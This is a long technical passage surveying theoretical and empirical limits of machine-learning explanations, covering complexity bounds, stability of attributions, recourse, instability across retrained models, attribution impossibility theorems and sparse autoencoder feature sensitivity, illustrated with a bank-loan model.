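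Pure noise doesn't make an explanation longer. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses usually has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but even the best model has a log perplexity of 10,000 bits on it. "Every sequence is equally likely" is a short and complete explanation of that model. The theorem matters when a good model can predict the outputs but no short program can produce them. In Suzuki and Wang's extreme example, the only correct answer to a task is one long string with no pattern. A model can learn to output this string every time, but a complete explanation of that model must contain it.

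The theorem therefore rules out a short and complete explanation of a good model in a complex environment. Suzuki and Wang conclude that we should usually give up completeness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for our purpose. We could instead replace the model with a simple surrogate, which can have a short and complete explanation but will perform worse.

But the theorem doesn't show how much faithfulness we have to give up. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work. An explanation that is right 99% of the time might be nearly as long as a complete one, or it might be a single sentence. So we can't use the theorem to justify any particular error in an explanation.

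### How long is too long?

A program can always produce an output by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much greater than the length of the output. The minimum explanation length that the theorem requires is therefore almost zero for the loan model's yes-or-no decisions, and at most about 300 words for a 300-word chatbot reply, which anyone could read.

Suzuki and Wang's definition also allows explanations that don't say why a model gave its output. If a model always gives the same output for a certain input, that output completely describes its behaviour on that input. An applicant who reads the word "refused" has a completely faithful explanation in this sense but doesn't know why the bank refused them. Suzuki and Wang point out that their theorem also covers a network's internal workings if its internal values count as part of the output. This could greatly raise the minimum length, because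 a large network has far more internal values than its answer has words.

The theorem requires a longer explanation for the whole model than for a single answer. Suppose a model has memorized the phone numbers of a million people, each with ten random digits. Explaining one answer takes only ten digits. But the theorem also applies if we treat all million questions as one input and all million answers as one output, so a complete explanation of the model must hold about as much information as ten million digits. Reading that many digits would take about 150 hours at the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite.

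A language model that has memorised many unrelated facts is in the same position. Suzuki and Wang can't measure how complex a real environment is, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. They argue instead that if a short program could write good text, people would probably not have needed large language models to do it. Memorised facts are more direct evidence of complexity, at least for the part of a model's performance that depends on them.

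### Rao's limits

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) starts from the model's complexity instead of the environment's. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as model f on every input. Rao proves that a perfect explanation must have complexity K(f), and that any clearly simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input. If a simpler explanation matched the model everywhere, its program would compute f and be shorter than K(f), which contradicts the definition. This result formalizes Rudin's argument that a simple surrogate for an opaque model must be wrong somewhere.

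Rao's theorem directly gives the ten-million-digit minimum for the phone-number model. Suzuki and Wang's theorem can show that a good model has to be complex, which Rao's can't, because it doesn't involve the environment or the model's performance.

K(f) measures the complexity of the model's behavior, and that behavior may be much simpler than the network that produces it. If a billion-parameter network followed the three-condition loan rule exactly, that rule would completely describe its decisions. So a large network may still have a short, faithful explanation.

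Rao also defines the curve of error against length for any model. One function gives the smallest error possible at a given length, and another gives the shortest length that keeps the error within a given bound. If we measure length by the number of conditions, the loan model's smallest error with two conditions is 12.5%, and an error below 10% requires three conditions. No explanation of this model could satisfy a regulator who demanded at most two conditions and at most 10% error.

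Some of Rao's broader claims are weaker than they look. According to one theorem, no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. But Rao proves only that a simple explanation is wrong on at least one input. For a yes-or-no model, that could mean one wrong answer in a billion, a negligible average error. The theorem is useful to a regulator who needs the explanation to be right on every input, but it doesn't show that average error must be high.

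Rao also considers models whose yes-or-no answers are completely random, and proves that any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The paper claims this for any explanation noticeably shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation that lists three-quarters of the answers and says "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Trained models aren't random, so short explanations of them could be wrong much less often.

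Rao constructs an approximate explanation of a smooth function by dividing the range of each input into intervals and listing one output for each combination of intervals. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 entries and ten inputs need ten billion. These counts are upper limits, since a model that uses only one of its ten inputs needs only ten entries. Rao adds that if the inputs that occur in practice vary in only a few ways, the explanation's length depends on the number of those ways rather than the number of inputs.

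Rao suggests that making an explanation longer brings diminishing returns, but the supporting theorem applies only beyond some unspecified length. The theorem is trivially true once the explanation is as long as the shortest program that computes the model, because the error is then zero. On the loan curve, the gains don't shrink steadily, since the first condition adds 25 percentage points of agreement, the second adds none and the third adds 12.5.

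### Reading a long explanation in parts

Both theorems are about length, and it takes a separate argument to show that a long explanation is impossible to interpret. In some cases this is clearly true. A language model's parameters completely describe its behaviour, but even a small model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits when stored at 4 bits each. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading nonstop could get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters would take seven years.

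One objection is that people often use long documents without reading them from start to finish, as when they look up a number in a phone directory. A long explanation could likewise have an index, or a program could answer questions about the model one at a time.

Suzuki and Wang answer a related objection, that a long explanation might be easy to understand because it is regular. They reply that we could then use the regularity to write a shorter explanation, which the theorem also rules out. Their reply works for a million repetitions of "01" but not for a phone directory, because alphabetical order makes the directory easy to use without making the numbers any more compressible.

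The theorem applies to each input separately, so it also limits the part of an explanation that a person reads about one case. But that limit is at most roughly the length of the output, so it doesn't prevent people from looking things up. A person still cannot hold a complete explanation of a complex model in mind all at once.

A short explanation can also look easier to use than it is. One sentence completely describes a perfect chess player: "Consider every possible continuation of the game and choose a move that leads to the best result you can force." Nobody could follow it, because there are far too many continuations. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their theorem ignores computing time, so even an explanation short enough to memorise may be useless for predicting what a model will do.

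Whether reading an explanation in parts is enough depends on the question. A refused applicant needs only the part about their own case. An auditor may need to know whether the phone's brand ever affects a decision, and can't learn that from individual cases without checking them all. A short general statement such as "The phone's brand never affects the decision" can answer the question, and neither theorem prevents an incomplete statement from being entirely true. But if the bank's model used the applicant's postcode, an auditor who asked only about phones would get a true answer and miss the discrimination.

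## Whether an explanation should stay the same when little has changed

Suppose a bank refuses two applicants with nearly identical records, and tells one that the reason was income and the other that it was savings. Or suppose the bank retrains its model and then gives a different main reason for refusing the same applicant. Either way, people would suspect that the reasons are arbitrary, even if each explanation is short and faithful.

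The two complaints need separate treatment because the applicants with similar records have different inputs to the same model, while retraining changes the model and leaves the input the same. A method can be stable under small changes to the input and still give a different explanation every time the bank retrains.

### Similar inputs

The usual measure of stability between similar inputs is the max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues, the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input x:

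max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r,

where Φ gives the explanation's scores. In practice, researchers sample random inputs near x and take the largest change they find.

Subhash and colleagues collect several variants. One divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, so that an abrupt jump is rated much worse than a gradual drift. Another takes the average change instead of the largest, so that one rare jump doesn't determine the result. A third uses percentage changes, because otherwise multiplying every score in the explanation by ten would make a method look ten times less stable.

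People want this kind of stability because they reuse explanations. Someone who reads why a model refused one applicant will assume that the same reasons apply to similar applicants. Attackers can also exploit instability. Subhash and colleagues describe how someone could invisibly alter a medical image so that the model's diagnosis stays the same but the heat map moves away from the tumour. Stable explanations may also help people predict what a model will do in new cases. Tadesse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nofshin and colleagues in which people made such predictions better with stable explanations, but audited models better with faithful ones.

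An explanation that is the same for every input is stable but useless. A faithful explanation has to change when the model does something different. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone who earns at least €2,000 a month, so it refuses an applicant who earns €1,999 and approves one who earns €2,001. If the baseline is a person with no income, the score for income is 0 for the first applicant and 1 for the second. A method that gave both the same score would be wrong about at least one of them.

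An explanation's stability means little until we compare it with the model's. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much more than the model does near an input, it must have large infidelity somewhere near that input. So an explanation is faulty if it changes sharply while the model's behaviour barely changes, but it may be accurate if both change sharply.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

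Gradients often change much faster than the model's output. A common remedy is smoothing, which replaces the explanation of an input with an average over nearby inputs. The best-known version, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input N times and averages the gradients:

Φ_smooth(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εₙ),

where εₙ is the noise in the nth copy. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations around x. Researchers disagree about what smoothing does to faithfulness.

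Subhash and colleagues write that smoothing "can drastically reduce faithfulness", citing *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020). That paper compared an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, with a version trained to ignore small changes to the pixels. The two networks' gradients look very different. But as Bansal and colleagues averaged over more noisy copies, up to 800, the ordinary network's heat maps became up to about 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of the specially trained one. Someone who saw only the smoothed maps might conclude that the networks work in much the same way. This is evidence that smoothing can hide differences between models, which is a reason to worry about faithfulness, though the comparison doesn't measure faithfulness directly.

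Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity and found that smoothing usually lowered it. On images of handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient reduced its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were much smaller on photographs, where infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Smoothing made neither score worse in any of their comparisons, which covered three methods and three sets of images.

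Both results can be right, as the function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) shows. It rises steadily apart from tiny, rapid waves, but its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(100x), swings between −9 and 11. The gradient is 11 at x = 0, while its average over the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is about 0.95.

| Step from x = 0 | Actual change in f | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
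| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 11 | 0.95 |

The smoothed gradient is much more faithful for large steps and much less faithful for tiny ones. It also nearly equals the gradient of g(x) = x, so smoothing makes two different functions look alike, as it did with Bansal and colleagues' networks. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity using large changes to the images, such as blanking out whole squares, for which smoothing should help.

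Their theorem gives conditions under which it must help. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original explanations nearby. C₁ is small if the model responds to the tested changes in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel when averaged. Smoothing is guaranteed not to raise infidelity above the neighbourhood's average if C₂ + 2√C₁ is at most 1. The rippled function easily meets this condition for steps of size 1.

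Smoothing does harm when it averages over real differences in the model's behaviour. For example, the gradient of f(x) = |x| at x = 0.1 is 1, which predicts the effect of any small step exactly. But the average gradient from −0.4 to 0.6 is only 0.2, because the function slopes downward below zero. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on how large a change the user wants to know about. Tadesse and colleagues found that adjusting SmoothGrad's settings can change faithfulness and stability in unintuitive ways, so it is safer to measure both than to assume a trade-off.

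A lower infidelity score may not make an explanation more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained some networks to recognise an animal from its picture and others to rely on a caption beside it, then asked 16 people to tell from heat maps whether a network used the picture or the caption. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, the same as guessing. With an explanation designed to minimise infidelity for this task, they reached 88%.

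Another way to get stable explanations is to train a smoother model. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to images, gradients stayed about 36 times as similar, by one measure, in networks trained to ignore small changes as in ordinary networks. These gradients needed no smoothing, so nothing about the model was averaged away. But the networks were less accurate, with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifying 75.6% of test photographs correctly and the version trained to ignore small changes classifying 56.3%.

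An explanation can change even when the model and the input stay the same. Bansal and colleagues show that LIME can explain the same prediction differently when it is rerun with a new random seed. Unlike a jump in the explanation that reflects a jump in the model's behavior, this variation contains no information about the model, so there is no reason to tolerate it.

### Advice on how to change a decision

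A refused applicant often wants recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a different decision. It also seems fair to give similar people similar advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that for some models no feature attribution can do both.

They suppose that a person with input x can move at most a distance δ. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards some input y within reach that gives the person a good enough result:

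Φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0.

To provide recourse, an attribution only has to point in a direction that leads to a good result, and any such direction will do. If no good result is within reach, the attribution can be anything. The stability requirement is that the attribution method Φ be continuous, meaning that it never jumps. The theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after a change to the input, such as getting approved or raising a credit score by some amount. For each such goal, there is a continuous model for which no continuous attribution method provides recourse to everyone who could have it.

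One of Fokkema and colleagues' examples comes from van Erven's failed attempts to submit a photograph for a Dutch railway card. A website accepts a photograph only if the person contrasts enough with the background. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose the website accepts the photograph if x² is at least 1. The user can change x by up to 1. The arrows show the direction in which a user with a rejected photograph has to move:

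accepted | −1 ← ← ← ← 0 → → → → 1 | accepted

If the person is slightly brighter than the background, only brightening them further will work, so Φ must be positive. If they are slightly darker, only darkening them further will work, so Φ must be negative. A continuous function that is negative on the left and positive on the right has to be 0 in the middle. But at x = 0 the photograph is still rejected, and a score of 0 gives the user no direction.

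In this example, a continuous method fails only at the exact midpoint. Near the midpoint, its scores have the right sign but are tiny, so a user might reasonably think brightness hardly matters. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that the model would accept. It always provides recourse when there is any, but its advice flips from "darker" to "brighter" at the midpoint. Fokkema and colleagues also construct cases in which LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad fail to provide recourse.

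The theorem shows only that such models exist. It does not apply to linear models, because the same direction improves everyone's score. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest letting an explanation contain several attributions, so that a user in the middle could read "make the person brighter or darker". Similarly, in the earlier loan model, which requires a clean record and either a job or savings, an applicant with only a clean record should hear about both options. If the method can give only one, advice that changes abruptly is better than advice that weakens until it recommends nothing.

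### When the bank retrains its model

Suppose that 95% of applicants have both a job and savings or neither. The bank trains a model that ignores savings and approves anyone with a clean record and a job. A year later it trains another, which ignores jobs and approves anyone with a clean record and savings. The two models can disagree about at most 5% of applicants, so the bank might not notice the difference. But their Shapley scores for an approved applicant who has everything, compared with a baseline person who has a past default and neither a job nor savings, are very different:

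| | No default | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the job | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Model that uses savings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first two rows are each exactly right about their own model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that this problem has no perfect solution. They define three properties of a ranking of features by importance. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

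The proof assumes that training can produce one model that gives the job a higher score than savings and another that does the reverse.

1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either the job or savings first. Say it is the job.
2. Because the ranking is stable, it also puts the job first for the model that gives savings a higher score.
3. Because it is faithful to that model, it must put savings first. This is a contradiction, and the same argument works if the ranking starts with savings.

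The argument depends entirely on the assumption that models with opposite feature rankings exist, which follows from the large sets of equally good models that Rudin and others study. If two features are statistically interchangeable, swapping their roles in a good model produces an equally good model with the opposite ranking. A training method with no built-in preference is then equally likely to rank either feature first.

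Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also about equally important. In a standard breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but differed in importance, and its flip rate was only 2%. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, Caraker and colleagues found correlated features but no unstable rankings.

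To see how common the problem is, they surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each with different random seeds. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. One pair is enough, so datasets with many features have many chances to qualify. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The survey therefore shows that most datasets contain some unreliable comparisons, but it doesn't show that unreliable comparisons are the majority. It may also have missed some unstable pairs, since 20 models are too few to detect borderline cases reliably.

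The consequences for individuals could be large. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given for refusal varied between models.

The survey used only boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Explanations of neural networks may be less stable. On the breast cancer data, 87% of all feature pairs were unstable across 20 small neural networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. When the researchers explained a single network repeatedly, only 11% of pairs were unstable, so little of the instability came from randomness in SHAP's calculations. The evidence for language models is still preliminary. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned a small one, DistilBERT, with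 five different seeds and found that 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had an unstable order of importance. They measured importance by attention weights, which are not Shapley values, and the theorem doesn't formally cover this case.

### How lopsided the scores become

Boosted trees tend to exaggerate the difference between two correlated features. Suppose the first tree splits the applicants by job. This captures the job's information and also the part that savings share with it. If the correlation between the two is ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variation in savings is left for later trees to use. Caraker and colleagues estimate that in a model with T trees the job will account for T/(2 − ρ²) splits and savings for (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits, the ratio of the scores is

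1 / (1 − ρ²).

This grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. If half of the applicants have a job, half have savings, and 95% have both or neither, the correlation is 0.9. The formula then gives the job more than five times the score of savings, although neither predicts repayment better than the other. With another random seed, savings could have the same advantage.

The measured ratios are smaller. These are the numbers of splits on the favoured feature for each split on another in the same correlated group:

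| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees up to six splits deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

The imbalance grows with correlation, but the formula overstates it about fivefold when the correlation is 0.95. The formula assumes that a tree captures all of a feature's signal, whereas a single split captures only part of it. Replacing ρ² with about 0.6ρ² fits the one-split trees much better.

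The ratio differs for other kinds of model. The lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others, which makes the ratio infinite. A random forest trains its trees independently, so no feature gains an advantage by coming first, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. Caraker and colleagues derive both results from theory and don't test them.

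### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models with different random seeds and averages each feature's scores. For each pair of features, they then compute

Z = |average difference in score| / (s / √M),

where M is the number of models and s is the standard deviation of the difference across them. If Z is below 1.96, the difference could easily be due to the random seeds, and they report a tie.

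On artificial data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. But 25 models are not always enough. For the features worst perimeter and worst area, averaging over 25 reduced the flip rate only from 44.8% to 29.8%. The rate fell to zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare with the first. For a flip rate of 5%, their formula requires at least 2.71 × s²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference in average score. For this pair, that is about 120 models.

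The bank could avoid the extra training by dropping one of the two features, such as savings, from the data. Retraining could then no longer cause a switch between savings and the job. But dropping a feature would change the model, and some applicants could be denied a loan as a result, whereas DASH leaves every decision unchanged.

### Whose model does the average explain?

Leaving the decisions alone also has a drawback, because the averaged scores are stable but no longer describe the one model, out of 25, that the bank uses. Suppose the bank uses the model that ignores savings. The bank refuses an applicant with a clean record but no job or savings, and explains that a job and savings matter equally. She saves for a year, applies again and is refused again, because her savings made no difference to the model.

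Caraker and colleagues reply that explanations have two purposes, to find out what a particular model learned and to find out what models of this kind learn from the data. Averaging serves the second purpose. They accept that a fixed model's ranking is reproducible, and that the instability appears only when someone retrains the model or compares it with others. For debugging a model in use, they recommend reporting the average alongside the model's own scores, with a warning that the model's own scores are unstable.

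This answer suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer and might otherwise publish a ranking that depends on a random seed. It works less well for lenders. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal letter could describe income and the ratio of debt to income as "jointly the primary risk factors". That may describe the data fairly, but it would be false if the lender's model used only one of them.

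The bank could remove the conflict by making its decisions with the average of the models. The Shapley scores of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' scores, so the bottom row of the table above would be faithful to the model in use. But the bank would have to run all the models and decide how to treat an applicant with a job but no savings, for whom the average output is 1/2.

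Even a refused applicant has some use for the other models, because the bank may have retrained by the time she applies again. According to the current model's explanation, she needs a job, but next year's model might use only savings. If she gets a job and builds up her savings, either model will approve her. A tie between the two features could mean that either is enough, as in the original loan model, or that each model requires a different one, so the bank would have to tell her which.

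## How often explanations miss what matters or flag what does not

An explanation can leave out features that matter or include features that don't. Sensitivity (the share of relevant features it includes) and specificity (the share of irrelevant ones it leaves out) measure these two errors. Both depend on what the reader wants to know, because that determines which features are relevant.

The approved loan applicant has a clean record, a job and savings. We compute Shapley scores by comparing this applicant with someone who has a past default and neither a job nor savings. The scores are 2/3 for "no default", 1/6 each for job and savings, and 0 for phone brand. Suppose we flag every feature whose score exceeds a threshold and use the flags to answer two questions.

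| Question | Threshold | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which single change would reverse this decision? | 0 | no default, job, savings | 1 | 1/3 |
| Which single change would reverse this decision? | 0.5 | no default | 1 | 1 |
| Which features does the model use at all? | 0 | no default, job, savings | 1 | 1 |
| Which features does the model use at all? | 0.5 | no default | 1/3 | 1 |

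Only a past default would reverse the decision by itself, because either the job or the savings is enough without the other. A threshold of 0.5 therefore correctly picks out the one feature that could reverse the decision alone, but it misses the other two features the model uses. A threshold of 0 finds all three, but an applicant who thought each one could reverse the decision alone would worry needlessly about losing the job. No threshold works for both purposes, so we can't give an error rate for these scores until we know how someone will use them.

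### Two axioms against the two errors

The first axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues rules out one kind of miss by requiring that a feature get credit if it alone changes the output. Their second rules out one kind of false alarm by requiring that an unused feature get no credit. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both axioms. The first axiom follows from completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the whole change in output, because a feature that changed alone must get all the credit.

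These guarantees are narrow. Most applicants differ from the baseline in several features, and the first axiom does not apply to them. Suppose a bank sends a joint application for review if exactly one of the two partners has signed it. The baseline form has no signatures and the actual form has both, so the system outputs 0 (no review) for each form. In the Shapley calculation, whichever signature we add first raises the output to 1, and the second returns it to 0. Each signature gets the average of +1 and −1, which is 0.

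Both axioms hold, and the scores add up correctly. But the scores flag neither signature, even though removing either one would send the form for review. The scores' sensitivity is 0 for both questions in the table.

### Four requirements that conflict

The choice of baseline can also determine which features an explanation misses. Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no attribution method can meet four requirements at once: specificity, additivity, completeness and baseline invariance. Their specificity is the second axiom above, that an unused input gets a score of zero. Additivity means that when two models are added together, their scores add too. Completeness has the same meaning as before. Baseline invariance means that two baselines with the same model output must give the same ranking of features.

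Their counterexample is the model F = x₁ − x₂ with the input (1, 0), for which the output is 1. The baselines (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both give an output of 0. Jia and colleagues derive the scores from a general theorem, but for this model we can work them out directly:

1. F is the sum of a model that uses only x₁ and a model that uses only x₂. By additivity, we can explain each one separately.
2. By specificity, each of these models gives nothing to the input it doesn't use. By completeness, the input it does use gets the whole change.
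3. From (−1, −1), x₁ has risen by 2, which adds 2 to the output, and x₂ has risen by 1, which subtracts 1. The scores are 2 and −1.
4. From (1, 1), x₁ hasn't moved, and x₂ has fallen by 1, which adds 1. The scores are 0 and 1, so the order has reversed.

The same thing happens with the loan. The bank would also refuse someone with a clean record but no job or savings. With that person as the baseline, "no default" scores 0, and job and savings score 1/2 each. A threshold of 0 now misses "no default", the only feature whose change would reverse the decision, and flags job and savings, though changing either one wouldn't reverse it.

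Baseline invariance is the requirement most open to doubt. Jia and colleagues argue that black, white and grey images are equally sensible baselines for a picture, so the choice between them shouldn't determine which pixels matter. The two loan baselines, however, set up different comparisons, so their scores can reasonably differ. But a reader who sees a score of 0 without the baseline may wrongly conclude that the clean record is unimportant.

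Jia and colleagues propose replacing scores with "sound explanations", which give the reader, in understandable form, all the information that determines the output. For a model that predicts pancreatic cancer, they cut the inputs from 5,427 to 83 and retrained it. The retrained model ranks a random patient who develops the cancer above a random patient who doesn't 82.6% of the time, down only slightly from 83.4%. The list of 83 inputs can't leave out anything the model uses, because the model receives nothing else. It can still flag inputs that don't matter, since many of them may make no difference to the prediction for a particular patient.

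### When scores are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask how well anyone could answer a question about a model from its attribution scores. They treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output doesn't depend on income for inputs close to a given applicant's, and the alternative that it does. The user decides from the scores whether to reject the null hypothesis, and can make that decision partly at random.

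Let h be the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis after seeing a model's scores. Then

specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h over all models for which the null hypothesis is true,

sensitivity = the smallest value of h over all models for which the alternative is true.

Both are worst cases, as in ordinary statistics, where a test has to keep its promised error rate whatever the truth turns out to be. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. These always add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear attribution method,

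specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

In the worst case, a user with the scores does no better than one without them. A method is "linear" here if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

Two models of income show why the theorem holds. Both output 0 for the baseline, someone with no income, and 0.6 for an applicant who earns €2,000 a month. One model's output keeps rising with income, while the other's peaks at €1,500 and is already falling at €2,000. By completeness, income gets a score of 0.6 in both. A user who wants to know whether a raise would help sees the same score for both models, and so rejects "a raise would help" with the same probability p. The sensitivity is then at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p.

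Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen at any input. For any behaviour near the applicant and any score, there is a model with both. The theorem of Fokkema and colleagues about stable advice, by contrast, concerns inputs near the point where the advice has to flip. Bilodeau and colleagues' result requires the baseline to include inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, because that is where the model is changed. It also requires a class of models rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

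The plain gradient doesn't use a baseline, so this trick doesn't work on it. For a small enough change to one feature, a gradient-based test can detect with perfect sensitivity and specificity whether the output responds noticeably. The test fails for larger changes, as with the function that is already flat at the input.

### What the worst case leaves open

A worst-case guarantee fails if even one unusual model violates it, but a bank's model may not be unusual. If the bank's model is linear, a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a user who knows that distance can work out which way to move the feature, unless the distance is zero. If the bank has built its model so that a higher income never lowers the output, that model can't be confused with the one that peaks at €1,500.

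Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at average performance. In a family of simple curves, they prove that for certain baselines the sign of the score is wrong more than a quarter of the time. One example is explaining the output of f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 3/4, the score is a/4 − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. But the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive whenever a is above 1/2. In the roughly 31% of cases where a falls between these values, a user who trusts the sign will lower x when raising it would increase the output.

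Their experiments covered five tables of data, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained the predictions on 20 test cases. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether small changes to the feature made much difference. They found the true answers by changing the feature and rerunning the network.

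For almost every dataset and question, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at every threshold. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they describe the model's behavior near the input, which the questions were also about. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, but that test was severe because each "feature" was a single pixel, and people usually look for regions in a heat map. A bigger practical problem is that the researchers could not predict from a dataset which method would work on it.

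In one of the paper's examples, a study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that a value near zero isn't enough to establish this, because a feature can score zero and still matter, as both signatures did. It doesn't show that the researchers were wrong about any particular rule.

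### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest working out exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model. To learn whether income affects the output near this applicant, we can try random incomes within a distance δ and report an effect only if the output moves by more than ε. If income has no effect, the output never moves, so the specificity is 1. With n queries, the sensitivity is

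1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L is a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of revealing an effect that exists, and five queries reach a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed rises quickly when features have to change together. Detecting an effect of ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, with more than 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries. This is feasible for a small model but not for thousands of pixels, unless we know something about the model that narrows the search.

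For the loan model, four queries are enough to find every change that reverses the decision on its own. The bank can run them instantly and put the result in its letter. The applicant can't query the model, so direct queries help only if someone with access asks the applicant's question.

### Texts that a feature should catch

The same two errors affect the features that sparse autoencoders find inside language models. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, so a feature named "harmful requests" may activate only on harmful requests and still miss many of them. Someone who used it to study how the model handles harmful requests would be studying only some of them.

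Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fire on text similar to the passages that activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that made it fire and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the feature, because a poor one would have produced the wrong kind of text and made the feature seem less sensitive than it was.

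Most features scored well in an autoencoder with a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B. But of the 1,347 features that a standard automatic test rated highly interpretable, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

The misses might have occurred because the language model's new passages were off the subject. To check, the researchers compared new passages with a feature's known examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that did not make the feature fire as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of those that did, so most of the misses seem to be genuine.

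The 6% figure may well be too low for autoencoders as a whole. Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, or that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. This removed 79% of the features in the widest autoencoders and left those that fire more often and are probably simpler.

Average sensitivity fell as the autoencoders got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This is unwelcome because researchers build wider autoencoders to find more specific concepts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, suggest that width may not be the cause. They studied a type of autoencoder that keeps the k highest-scoring features for each piece of text and sets the rest to zero. People often raise k along with the width, so Huang and colleagues varied the two separately and measured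 how often features stayed active when the text was paraphrased.

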